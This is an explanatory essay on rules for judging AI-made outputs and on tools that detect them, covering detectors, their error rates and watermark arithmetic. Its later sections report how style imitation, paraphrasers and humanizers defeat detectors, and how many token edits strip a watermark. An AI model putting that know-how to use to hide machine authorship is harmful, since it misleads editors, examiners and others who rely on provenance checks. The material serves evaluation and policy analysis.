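# Judging AI outputs by their origin or by their content: rules in science publishing, courts, education and safety evaluation

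## Two ways to write a rule about AI outputs

Journals, courts, universities, research funders and the organisations that test AI systems for safety all receive material written wholly or partly by machines. They handle it with two basic kinds of rule. Under an origin rule, the outcome depends on whether, or how far, a machine made the output. Under a content rule, it depends on properties of the output itself, such as its accuracy, validity or originality, regardless of who or what made it. Most institutions now combine the two, and many also require people to declare their use of AI or take responsibility for the result. The two kinds require different information, so they differ in how often they give the wrong result and in the resources they take to apply.

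Suppose a consultant gives a language model some notes and a table of river levels, and the model drafts a ten-page report on flood risk in a small town. The consultant then spends an afternoon correcting two figures, deleting a reference to a source that doesn't exist and rewriting the conclusion.

Under an origin rule, the town rejects the report because a model composed most of its sentences, and the afternoon's corrections do little to change that. The corrections matter much more under a content rule, because an engineer checks the figures, references and reasoning, and the town accepts the report if they are sound. A disclosure rule allows the use of AI but requires the person submitting the work to declare it, so the consultant could comply by adding a two-line declaration to the ten-page report. Under an accountability rule, the consultant may use any method but must sign the report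 and bear the penalty if a figure proves wrong. Supervised production establishes origin by watching the work being done, as in an invigilated or oral exam, instead of inferring it afterwards. The flood report is already written, so the consultant would have to redo it under supervision.

### Trigger, proof and penalty

Each of these rules has three parts: what triggers it, what proof it needs, and what follows from a breach. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, adopted an origin rule in July 2025. According to the Federal Register notice, the trigger is a grant application that is "substantially developed by AI" or contains sections that are. The proof is "the detection of AI", a phrase that doesn't specify who detects it or how. If AI is detected after an award, NIH may refer the case to the federal Office of Research Integrity as possible misconduct,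 and meanwhile disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

A content rule can be just as severe. *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) describes the penalties for fabricated references that the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* (科学技术与工程) set out in October 2026. The editors reject the manuscript and add its authors to a database of dishonest contributors. If the paper is already published, they retract it. All its authors face a ban of three to five years or a permanent ban, and the editors may write to their employers and funders.

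The two rules require different kinds of proof. To apply the NIH rule, someone must establish a fact about the past, which is how the text was written, weeks earlier and with nobody watching. The journal's editors must establish a fact about the text itself, such as whether a cited article exists, and anyone can repeat their search. Software that looks for traces of AI use in finished text sometimes flags human writing and sometimes misses AI writing. Content can also be hard to check. Looking up a reference takes a minute, but a specialist may need weeks to check a long argument.

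Real rules often combine the two approaches. *Science Technology and Engineering* also counts it as fabrication when authors list many works they never read, or present a second-hand citation as a direct one. Both are again facts about the past, which a flawless bibliography can conceal. Under Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools*, editors who find "AI-hallucinated" references during review reject the paper permanently, unless the authors can show that the references were not hallucinations. The rule refers to AI, but in practice editors start the process when they can't find a cited article, and the authors then have to explain. Authors who merely garbled a real reference can do this by supplying the correct one.

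Some origin rules depend on the honesty of the people they apply to, because violations are very hard to prove. For its 2023 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) prohibited papers containing text generated by a language model. The program chairs conceded in ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* that such text is hard to detect. They planned no automated checks and would investigate only when someone raised a significant concern about a paper, following the same procedure as for plagiarism.

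Disclosure rules forbid less, but they have the same problem of proof, since an undeclared use is also a past event. Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, addresses this partly through its *Generative AI policies for journals*, which advise authors to keep prompts, outputs and tracked changes in case an editor wants to see them. The declaration that Elsevier recommends combines disclosure with accountability. Authors name the tool and their reason for using it, then state that they reviewed the content and take full responsibility for it. Elsevier also has a content rule, under which fabricated references may lead to rejection whatever the declaration contains.

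### Product and evidence

How much an output's origin matters depends on what the output is for. An output is a product when its own quality matters, and evidence when someone uses it to learn about the person behind it. A mathematical proof is a product. If every step follows, the theorem is true, and learning that a machine found the proof gives a reader no reason to doubt it. A legal argument is also mostly a product, because a judge can look up the precedents and see whether they support it. An exam essay is evidence, because the examiner reads it to find out what the student knows. A witness statement is also evidence, since the court wants to know what the witness remembers, and a model that makes the account smoother may make it less useful for that purpose.

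Google took the product view of search results early. On 8 February 2023, it told website owners that its ranking systems reward quality "rather than how content is produced" (Google, 2023). That suits someone who wants instructions for fixing a tap and doesn't care what the page's author can do without help.

The same rule would be useless to an examiner. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, Ansari (2026) argues that when everyone has a tool that can produce the essay, a mark no longer certifies that the student did the intellectual work. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Those with unguided access to AI did much better in practice but scored lower on an unaided exam in the same session, so their practice work was misleading evidence of what they could do alone. Ansari thinks it is now largely impossible to establish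 afterwards whether a human produced a piece of work. Institutions that need to know what students can do unaided should therefore test them under controlled conditions rather than try to detect machine text, and set other tasks to judge what students can do with the tools available.

Many outputs are both products to be used and evidence about the people who made them. Reviewers can judge a grant application as a plan and as a sample of how the applicant thinks. NIH stresses the second role when it declines to treat AI-developed applications as the "original ideas of applicants". A journal article is a product to a scientist who wants to use the result, and evidence about its author to a committee deciding whether to hire them. I doubt one rule would serve both the scientist and the committee well.

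### How much AI is too much

"Made by AI" is also a matter of degree. A program may only correct spelling. A model may translate a finished text, draft one from notes, as with the flood report, or write the whole thing from a one-line instruction. Autonomous agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of actions on their own, may also choose the subject and publish the result. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes a suspected case from March 2026, in which an account named TomWikiAssist wrote several encyclopedia articles and edited other pages.

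The program chairs of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) tried to classify the uses in the middle of this range for their 2023 conference. Under their policy (ACL, 2023), authors could use a model to polish their own sentences without disclosing it. If a model wrote routine background, they had to specify where and convince reviewers that they had checked it. If a model suggested a research idea, they were to acknowledge it. The chairs discouraged submissions in which a model supplied both the ideas and the text, because a human who did so would be a co-author, but authors could still argue their case. The STM Association, the publishers' trade body, listed nine kinds of use in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from correcting language to presenting generated material as real data, and chose not to define AI.

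Even a detailed scale of this sort assumes that its levels come in a fixed order. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale is enough, because one passage can be machine-generated and thoroughly reviewed, while another contains no machine-written sentences but owes its central idea to a model. The flood report is like the first passage. An origin rule that measures the machine's share of the words would rank it as worse than the second, which seems backwards if the town cares about who did the thinking.

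Springer Nature, another large publisher, now sorts uses of AI by their effect on scholarly judgement. The *Springer Nature journal policies* (August 2026) classify polishing language as green, or low-risk, and drafting explanatory summaries as amber, which requires human checking and disclosure. Generating conclusions and presenting them as human work is red, or forbidden. Fabricating citations is also red, and would be an offence even without AI.

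Publishers' rules on AI editing differ and are still changing. Springer's earlier policy page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted AI copy editing from declaration, but its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* states that authors should declare it. Elsevier exempts basic grammar checks but not substantive changes to sentence structure. Other publishers permit language editing and forbid "content generation", a distinction that Zaki (2026), in *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety*, finds clear only "until one asks where content begins". Zaki, a linguist who also edits and reviews, asks whether restructuring an argument, suggesting categories or translating an interview counts as generating content, a question that none of the policies fully settles.

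### Why institutions care about the source

The most common reason for an origin rule is that the source is a convenient proxy for quality. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022. The moderators' explanation, quoted in The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*, was that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". But a low average doesn't show that any particular answer is wrong, and the ban removed good answers along with bad ones. The moderators also wanted to protect volunteers' limited attention, which I find the stronger reason. According to the statement in Willison (2022), the answers took seconds to make and looked plausible, but finding an error often took a close reading by someone with expertise. Thousands of these answers were posted, more than the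 volunteers could handle.

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of that ban later published in *Information Systems Research*, compared Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit before and after the change. Answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex and received more upvotes, but the number of questions and answers fell, and fewer people seem to have contributed for the first time. Upvotes measure what readers liked, which is not quite the same as what was correct. In an accompanying experiment with 440 participants, people facing a restriction on AI content tried harder to show their knowledge, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect that effort to look knowledgeable rather than better answers.

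NIH also cites strain on its reviewers, and its remedy includes a limit of six applications per lead researcher per year, which it can enforce without proving who or what wrote them. It mentions fairness and originality too. Applicants compete for the same money, and one who lets a model do the thinking may gain an edge over one who does not. Fairness can also be a reason to allow AI use. When ICML announced its ban, a doctoral candidate in Toronto objected, in VentureBeat's *That's so meta*, to losing a tool with a legitimate use for a non-native speaker of English.

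Another concern is credit. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that text from ChatGPT is not original because it is "plagiarized from ChatGPT", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. This charge is odd because the same journals refuse to recognise ChatGPT as an author. The ACL chairs gave a better version of the concern when they said that a model's new idea most likely came from the work of other people, who go uncredited.

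Responsibility is the reason that editors agree on most widely. It justifies keeping models off the list of authors, but not keeping their sentences out of the paper. NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) carries the argument by *Nature*'s editors that authorship brings accountability and that a program cannot be accountable. *Nature* still allowed text written by a model, provided the authors documented the use.

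Some people want work done by humans, no matter how good AI models become. "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans," one influential editor told Adair.

### From bans to conditions, and partly back

Early bans soon followed ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Stack Overflow introduced one within about a week, and ICML did so in January 2023. New York City blocked ChatGPT in its 1,851 public schools, according to *ChatGPT faces backlash over plagiarism fears*. *Science* barred all AI-generated text, figures and images from its journals and classed violations as scientific misconduct in an editorial that Webster University Library dates to 26 January.

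In journal publishing, however, bans were never the norm. Of the policies Purdy studied in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, only that of the *Science* journals had forbidden AI-generated content. The journals lifted the ban on 16 November 2023. Authors could then use AI-written text if they disclosed it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, and supplied the full prompt and the version of the tool (Times Higher Education, *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, 2023). By November 2026, when the MIT Communication Lab (2023) last updated its guide for researchers, most publishers permitted AI use if it was disclosed. Universities have moved in a similar direction. Only 4 of the 55 policy documents that Ansari collected, a sample weighted towards Britain, prohibit AI by default.

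Origin rules have nonetheless been coming back, and the NIH notice was one example. On 20 March 2026, volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia accepted a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite articles. The stated reason, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, was that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". Their previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still use a model's suggestions for their own prose. The German-language Wikipedia had already adopted a broader ban, with almost two-thirds of participants in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

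Several Chinese journals tightened their rules within a few months. *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* (岳, 2026) collected statements from editors who, in the summer of 2026, were refusing manuscripts written mainly by AI, though at least one journal still allowed language polishing if authors declared it. By October some journals refused polishing too. *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* (新浪网, 2026) gives the example of *Wutai Mountain Studies* (五台山研究), whose editors had noticed what they believed were signs of AI in a few submissions: empty content, padding, disjointed logic, repetition and altered quotations. An editor could have rejected a paper for any of those faults without knowing whether AI had written it.

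## Telling afterwards whether a machine wrote something

An institution that applies an origin rule to a finished document often relies on a detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. Detectors have improved much since 2023. In recent tests, the best commercial ones almost never flagged ordinary human writing and caught nearly all the text that a model wrote from a plain prompt. They missed far more machine-written text when someone had disguised it. An institution can also learn little from a flag about how the person used the model, which is what most policies regulate.

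### How a detector reaches a verdict

Some detectors measure features that their designers chose in advance. The best known is perplexity, which is how surprising the words of a text are to a language model that predicts them one at a time. Models tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity suggests a machine. The commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", the amount by which the surprise varies through a text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested it in 2026. Other detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on texts of known origin to separate human writing from machine writing. They learn the distinguishing features from those texts. Pangram, another commercial detector, works this way. Its makers say they reduce false alarms by retraining it on human passages that it misclassified.

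Both methods give a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and class it as machine-written if the score reaches a set threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that score at or above the threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of machine texts that score below it. Raising the threshold makes false accusations rarer but lets more machine text through. The economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured this with 1,992 human passages and a matching set from each of four models. When they raised the threshold of Originality.ai, another commercial detector, from 0.1 to 0.9, its false positive rate fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, but the share of Claude Opus 4 text that it missed rose from 30% to 42%.

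Each vendor uses its own scale, so a threshold of 0.5 on one detector isn't comparable to 0.5 on another. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an institution first set a cap on the false positive rate, say 0.5%, and then adjust each detector's threshold until it stays under the cap on a sample of relevant human writing. The institution can then compare detectors by how much machine text each still catches.

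Long documents need to be split up before they are scored. NeurIPS (2026), a large AI conference, required papers in its position track to be substantially written by humans, and its chairs checked them with software called Pangram. Pangram cuts a paper into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and flags any window with an estimated probability of AI text above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. The ten-page flood report would make perhaps a dozen windows. If the model had drafted half the sentences in each, the report could score 100% even though the consultant wrote the other half.

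Smaller windows locate machine text more precisely but catch less of it. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers. These scored 100% on average with the default windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 62% with windows of about 50. The chairs chose 100 words, which alone reduced the share of real submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%.

An author accused of using AI has little evidence to examine. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector returns only a label and a number, whereas a plagiarism checker identifies the copied source. The number is also easy to misread, since a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that a machine wrote the text.

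### The limit on every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on the performance of any detector. The limit relates two quantities. The first is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect separation.

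The other quantity is the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any set of possible texts, a human writer and a machine each have some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if each text is as likely to be written by the human as by the machine, and 1 if no text could be written by both.

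The proof is short. At a given threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set. The machine's probability of landing in that set is the catch rate, and the human's probability is the false positive rate, so the catch rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV. Adding up the area under the best curve that this permits gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best possible detector would rank the machine text above the human text only about two times in three. With a false positive rate of 1%, it could catch at most 21% of machine text. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

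The theorem doesn't give the size of TV, and nobody can measure it directly for real prose. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve. In support, they show that bigger networks came closer to an artificial language they were learning, and that bigger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to human web text. The assumption is plausible, but later results suggest that models still don't write like people by default. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.9979 for every genre and model they tested. By the theorem's formula, that requires a TV of at least 0.93 for the texts in their sample. TV may be much smaller when a user asks the model to imitate a particular person, a case the theorem also covers.

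Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that it applies to one sample at a time. As the number of samples from the same source grows, the TV between the collections of human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance quadruples the number. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Longer passages also improved detection, even after software had paraphrased the machine text.

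This works well for the main example, a social media account with hundreds of posts, but is less useful to an examiner with a single essay. The simplest version of the result assumes that the samples are independent, whereas sentences in an essay share a topic and an author. A second theorem allows for dependence but needs more text. The samples must also share an origin, so a term's coursework helps only if the student produced all of it the same way.

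### What a flag is worth

Most of even a good detector's flags can be wrong if few of the documents are machine-made, but the flags are more reliable when machine text is common. Suppose a university checks 10,000 documents, of which a machine wrote 20% (the base rate). A detector that catches 80% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text will flag 1,600 of the 2,000 machine-made documents and 80 of the 8,000 human ones, so about 95% of its flags are right.

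Now suppose the base rate is 5% and the university uses a weaker detector, which catches 20% of machine text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. It flags 100 of the 500 machine-written documents and 190 of the 9,500 human-written ones, so about two in three flags are wrong. The table adds two more cases to separate the effect of the base rate from that of the detector.

| Base rate | Machine text caught | Human text flagged | Correct flags | False flags |
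|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1% | 1,600 | 80 |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 400 | 95 |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 100 | 190 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.02% | 100 | 2 |

The lower base rate by itself raises the share of flags that are false from 5% to 19%, and the weaker detector accounts for the rest of the increase. In the last row, the catch rate is still poor, but the false positive rate is 1 in 5,000 and false accusations almost disappear. An institution that most wants to avoid accusing innocent people should therefore look at the false positive rate first. A detector that misses four machine texts in five can still be fair to the people whose writing it checks, though it won't deter many cheats.

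### Tests on ordinary text

Companies that sell detectors publish many of the accuracy figures. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a false positive rate of 1 in 25,000 for the company's detector on academic essays. It also cites a rate of about 1 in 200 from a white paper by Turnitin, which sells a competing tool to universities. Each company tested its own detector on its own data.

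Outside tests broadly support the claim that false positives have become rare. Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, tested detectors on machine text and on human writing from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and product reviews. With thresholds tuned to each genre, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of human passages and missed at most 2% of machine text in any genre. The highest rates were 2.4% and 7% respectively for GPTZero, and 2.2% and 4.5% for Originality.ai. These thresholds were chosen using the test texts, which makes every product look more accurate. But with a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram still flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of each model's text.

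Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models and detector versions from June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Epoch AI also had three leading models write 297 passages from prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Pangram caught all of these, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller check in which Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts or on text from recent models.

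The largest sample of human writing comes from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts that a leading science journal published between 2009 and 2018. With a sample this size, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 900. Even that is far lower than the 1% in the first example above, though the result doesn't confirm the company's figure of 1 in 25,000. Student writing might be harder to classify, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays when only an outright "AI" verdict counts.

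These results don't apply to detectors in general. Jabarian and Imas also tested a free classifier trained on GPT-2 output, and it wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. A result from 2023 or from a free tool is poor evidence about the best product of 2026, and vice versa.

### Disguised, edited and mixed text

Those good results depend on the user not trying to hide the model's work. Epoch AI gave each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these new pieces, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Fiction was still fairly easy to catch, but each of the three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the scientific passages, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. Imitating a writer this way takes no special software, and most students have five old essays they could give a model.

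Text from a new model can be as hard to detect as deliberately disguised text. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version turned human-written abstracts into lists of key points and then wrote new abstracts from the lists. The detector Pangram, given 400 of these rewrites per version, missed 6.5% of those by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

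For the main part of their study, they trained their own detectors. A detector trained on a given model's rewrites caught nearly all of them. When they trained it only on earlier models from the same company, it caught more than 85% of the newer model's rewrites in 18 cases out of 20. In the other two cases, it caught 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer. These were also the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

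Training one detector on text from all 23 models did not fully solve the problem. That detector falsely flagged under 1% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. When the researchers instead ran 23 specialised detectors side by side and accepted a flag from any of them, the detectors together falsely flagged 12% of human abstracts. On 30 September 2026 Pangram retired the version they tested, so its figures may already be out of date. That rather supports the researchers' recommendation to recheck a detector whenever a major new model appears.

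Other users turn to paraphrasing software. When Sadasivan and colleagues ran machine text through a paraphraser several times, the share that one OpenAI detector caught fell from 100% to 60%, at a 1% false positive rate. Human raters still rated 89% of the paraphrases highly for grammar or writing quality. Commercial "humanizers" now offer the same service, and tests of them have produced very different results. When Jabarian and Imas used one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half or more of the text in most genres, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used Undetectable AI on machine rewrites of 642 academic abstracts, and Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the humanized versions. The two studies used different humanizers, genres and detector versions, so it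 is hard to know which difference mattered most. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning.

To test how detectors treat people who use AI only to improve their own prose, the same researchers had a model polish human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of the polished recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. They conclude that an honest writer who uses AI for editing is more likely to be punished than a cheat who uses a humanizer.

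But they had asked the model for better prose that sounded more human, which goes well beyond proofreading, and many institutions would call the result a rewrite. The NeurIPS chairs got different results with narrower requests, which they tested on 100-word passages from ten papers written before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or light copy-editing, but did flag those that a model had written or substantially rewritten. When a model wrote the end of a passage, Pangram never flagged it if the model's share was 20% or less. Ten papers is a small sample, but both tests are consistent with Pangram flagging wholesale rephrasing and not small corrections, regardless of who had the ideas.

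Some products label these cases "mixed". According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted as AI use. Applicants also submit several essays, which raises their risk of a false flag. If each essay has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged and the errors are independent, someone with five essays has almost a 5% chance of at least one false flag.

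Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares detectors on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 as human. The evidence for other languages is thinner and less encouraging. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of untouched Arabic articles and 88% of human articles that certain models had lightly polished.

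### Non-native writers and human judges

The best-known criticism of detectors dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) restates the finding and links it to perplexity, since people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors labelled far fewer of them as AI-generated.

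Whether the bias persists depends on the detector. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports Turnitin's reply that its own product showed a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. The outside tests that found the lowest false positive rates, by Epoch AI, Jabarian and Imas, and Nakajima and Mizuno, did not compare native and non-native writers, so there is still little evidence that the leading products avoid this bias.

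Free detectors can be very inaccurate on non-native writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native authors and on versions that professional editors had corrected. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised the rate for one detector from 25% to 32% and lowered it for another from 17% to 8%, although the author and the content stayed the same. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it shows how much style can affect detector results but can't measure a gap between native and non-native writers.

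A detector with no bias against unassisted non-native writing could still flag non-native writers more often than native ones. People writing in a second language have more reason to ask a model to polish a draft, and Pangram and GPTZero often flagged polished drafts in the test by Karr and colleagues. Autistic writers may also face false accusations, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

People who often use language models for writing can be good at recognising machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to label articles as human or AI. Those who rarely used language models did badly and were overconfident, but a majority vote of five frequent users got only 1 of 300 articles wrong. The researchers picked those five because they performed well, so a single teacher can't expect to match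 their result. Unlike detection software, the five could also mark suspicious phrases and explain their reasoning, which gives an accused author something to answer. Few institutions, though, could have five experts read every submission.

### Checking against the rule itself

Most policies allow some uses of AI and forbid others, so even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether someone broke the rules. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia make this argument in their September 2026 proposal, *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, by comparing two conference reviewers. One writes a full assessment and asks a model to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other pastes the confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, which breaks the rules, and then writes the whole review alone. A detector would be more likely to flag the first reviewer.

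They propose that an institution start with the exact rule someone may have broken, given that person's role and task. It then compares two hypotheses, that a permitted way of working produced the document and that a forbidden one did. It might report an estimated probability of 0.38 that the drafting was forbidden, and add that the estimate is unreliable for reviews under 300 words, rather than report "AI detected". It may also answer "insufficient evidence".

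A false positive in this scheme is someone who is flagged despite following the rules, including someone who used AI as the rules allow. Before it sees any cases, the institution has to decide how many such people it is willing to flag. It must also decide what to do about practices its policy leaves unclear, such as having a model expand a reviewer's brief notes into a full review.

A text alone often can't show whether a machine wrote it. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia concede that a review that a model corrected and one that it wrote from scratch can read alike. Most of the improvement in telling them apart would have to come from other evidence, such as declarations, earlier drafts and logs from approved tools, with the detector score as one item among several. Collecting that evidence costs money and exposes people's private working notes. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia have not yet tested their proposal,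 though they describe how to build a suitable benchmark by producing documents through known permitted and forbidden methods.

The NeurIPS chairs had already tried something similar on a small scale. They wrote a specific rule, tested Pangram on permitted and forbidden uses of AI, and combined its scores with other evidence. They rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, without review. For another 123, they let authors try to prove compliance with a version history showing their work before and after they used AI. Of the 178 rejected papers, 79 scored at least 80% and had authors whose other submissions had also raised concerns. Another 22 scored at least 50% and came from authors who had denied using AI or declared nothing. The chairs rejected the other 77 solely because they scored 90% or more, normally with no right of appeal. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would not allow that, because they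 think a detector's report should never be enough by itself for the most serious penalties.

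## Watermarks, provenance records and disclosure requirements

An institution doesn't have to guess at origin if someone recorded it when the work was made. The company that runs the model can put a watermark into the text, a statistical pattern that anyone with the key can test for. Software can attach a provenance record, which is signed or logged information about how it made or changed a file. The author can also declare the use of AI. Watermarks and provenance records need the company's cooperation and declarations need the author's, so all three work best when people have no reason to hide their use of AI.

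### The arithmetic of a text watermark

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The best-known text watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes the scores. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a function that uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. The split changes with each token, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in another.

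The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes each split and counts how many tokens in the text were green. Let T be the number of tokens and γ (gamma) the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person who doesn't know the key will pick about γT green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that:

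z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token human text would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. A passage with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 30/7.07 = 4.24, which about one human text in 90,000 would reach. If someone edits the passage until only 112 tokens are green, z falls to 12/7.07 = 1.70, which about one human text in 22 would reach. A test with a false positive rate of 1% requires a z of about 2.33, or 117 green tokens, so it would miss the edited passage.

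The editing needn't be very thorough. The passage had 30 more green tokens than chance predicts and now has 12, so about 60% of its tokens, or 120, no longer carry the watermark. If each split depends on one preceding token, changing 60 scattered tokens, less than a third of the passage, would be enough, because each change also scrambles the split for the next token. If each split depends on several preceding tokens, fewer changes are needed.

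Passage length also strongly affects z. With the same 65% of tokens green, z would be 1.90 for 40 tokens but 8.49 for 800.

A watermark avoids two problems of ordinary detectors. According to the theorem by Sadasivan and colleagues, the distance between human and machine text limits how well any detector can perform, and a watermark increases that distance for whoever holds the key. The false positive rate also doesn't depend on how predictable a person's prose is, because the key assigns the colours without regard to style. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that the finding of bias against non-native writers therefore doesn't transfer directly to watermarks, although a watermark may be easier to detect in some languages than in others.

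### What deployed watermarks can detect

Google's SynthID-Text, the most widely used watermark, has been in Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. The watermark changes how the model draws tokens from its probabilities without changing the probabilities themselves. The model draws several candidate tokens, and the key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom value for each. Candidates with higher values advance through a knockout tournament. The detector averages the values of the tokens in the text.

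Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" fit equally well as the next word, so the watermark key can determine which one is used. The key has no effect after "2 + 2 =", where there is only one good answer. Text that offers few such choices, including short passages, factual statements and computer code, therefore carries a weaker mark or none.

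Nemecek and colleagues tested how well the watermark from the public version of SynthID-Text could be detected in the output of two downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers to 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark, and set the threshold so that the test flagged 1% of the unmarked answers. The test caught 39% of the marked answers at 200 tokens for both models, and 59% and 56% at 400 tokens. For solutions to programming problems it did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 and 0.57. Between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

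These catch rates are much lower than Pangram's on undisguised text in Epoch AI's test, where it had no key. But the watermark test used a simple average and the default settings, and a company may use a stronger watermark or a better detector. The comparison does show that a watermark test isn't necessarily the more sensitive one.

There is little evidence for the objection many users raised when Anthropic announced its watermark, that it would spoil the output, especially code. In the same experiment, the watermark changed the prose no more than a different random seed did. With Gemma, about the same share of programs worked with and without the watermark. With Llama, the share fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small but real loss.

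### Rewriting, other models and missing access

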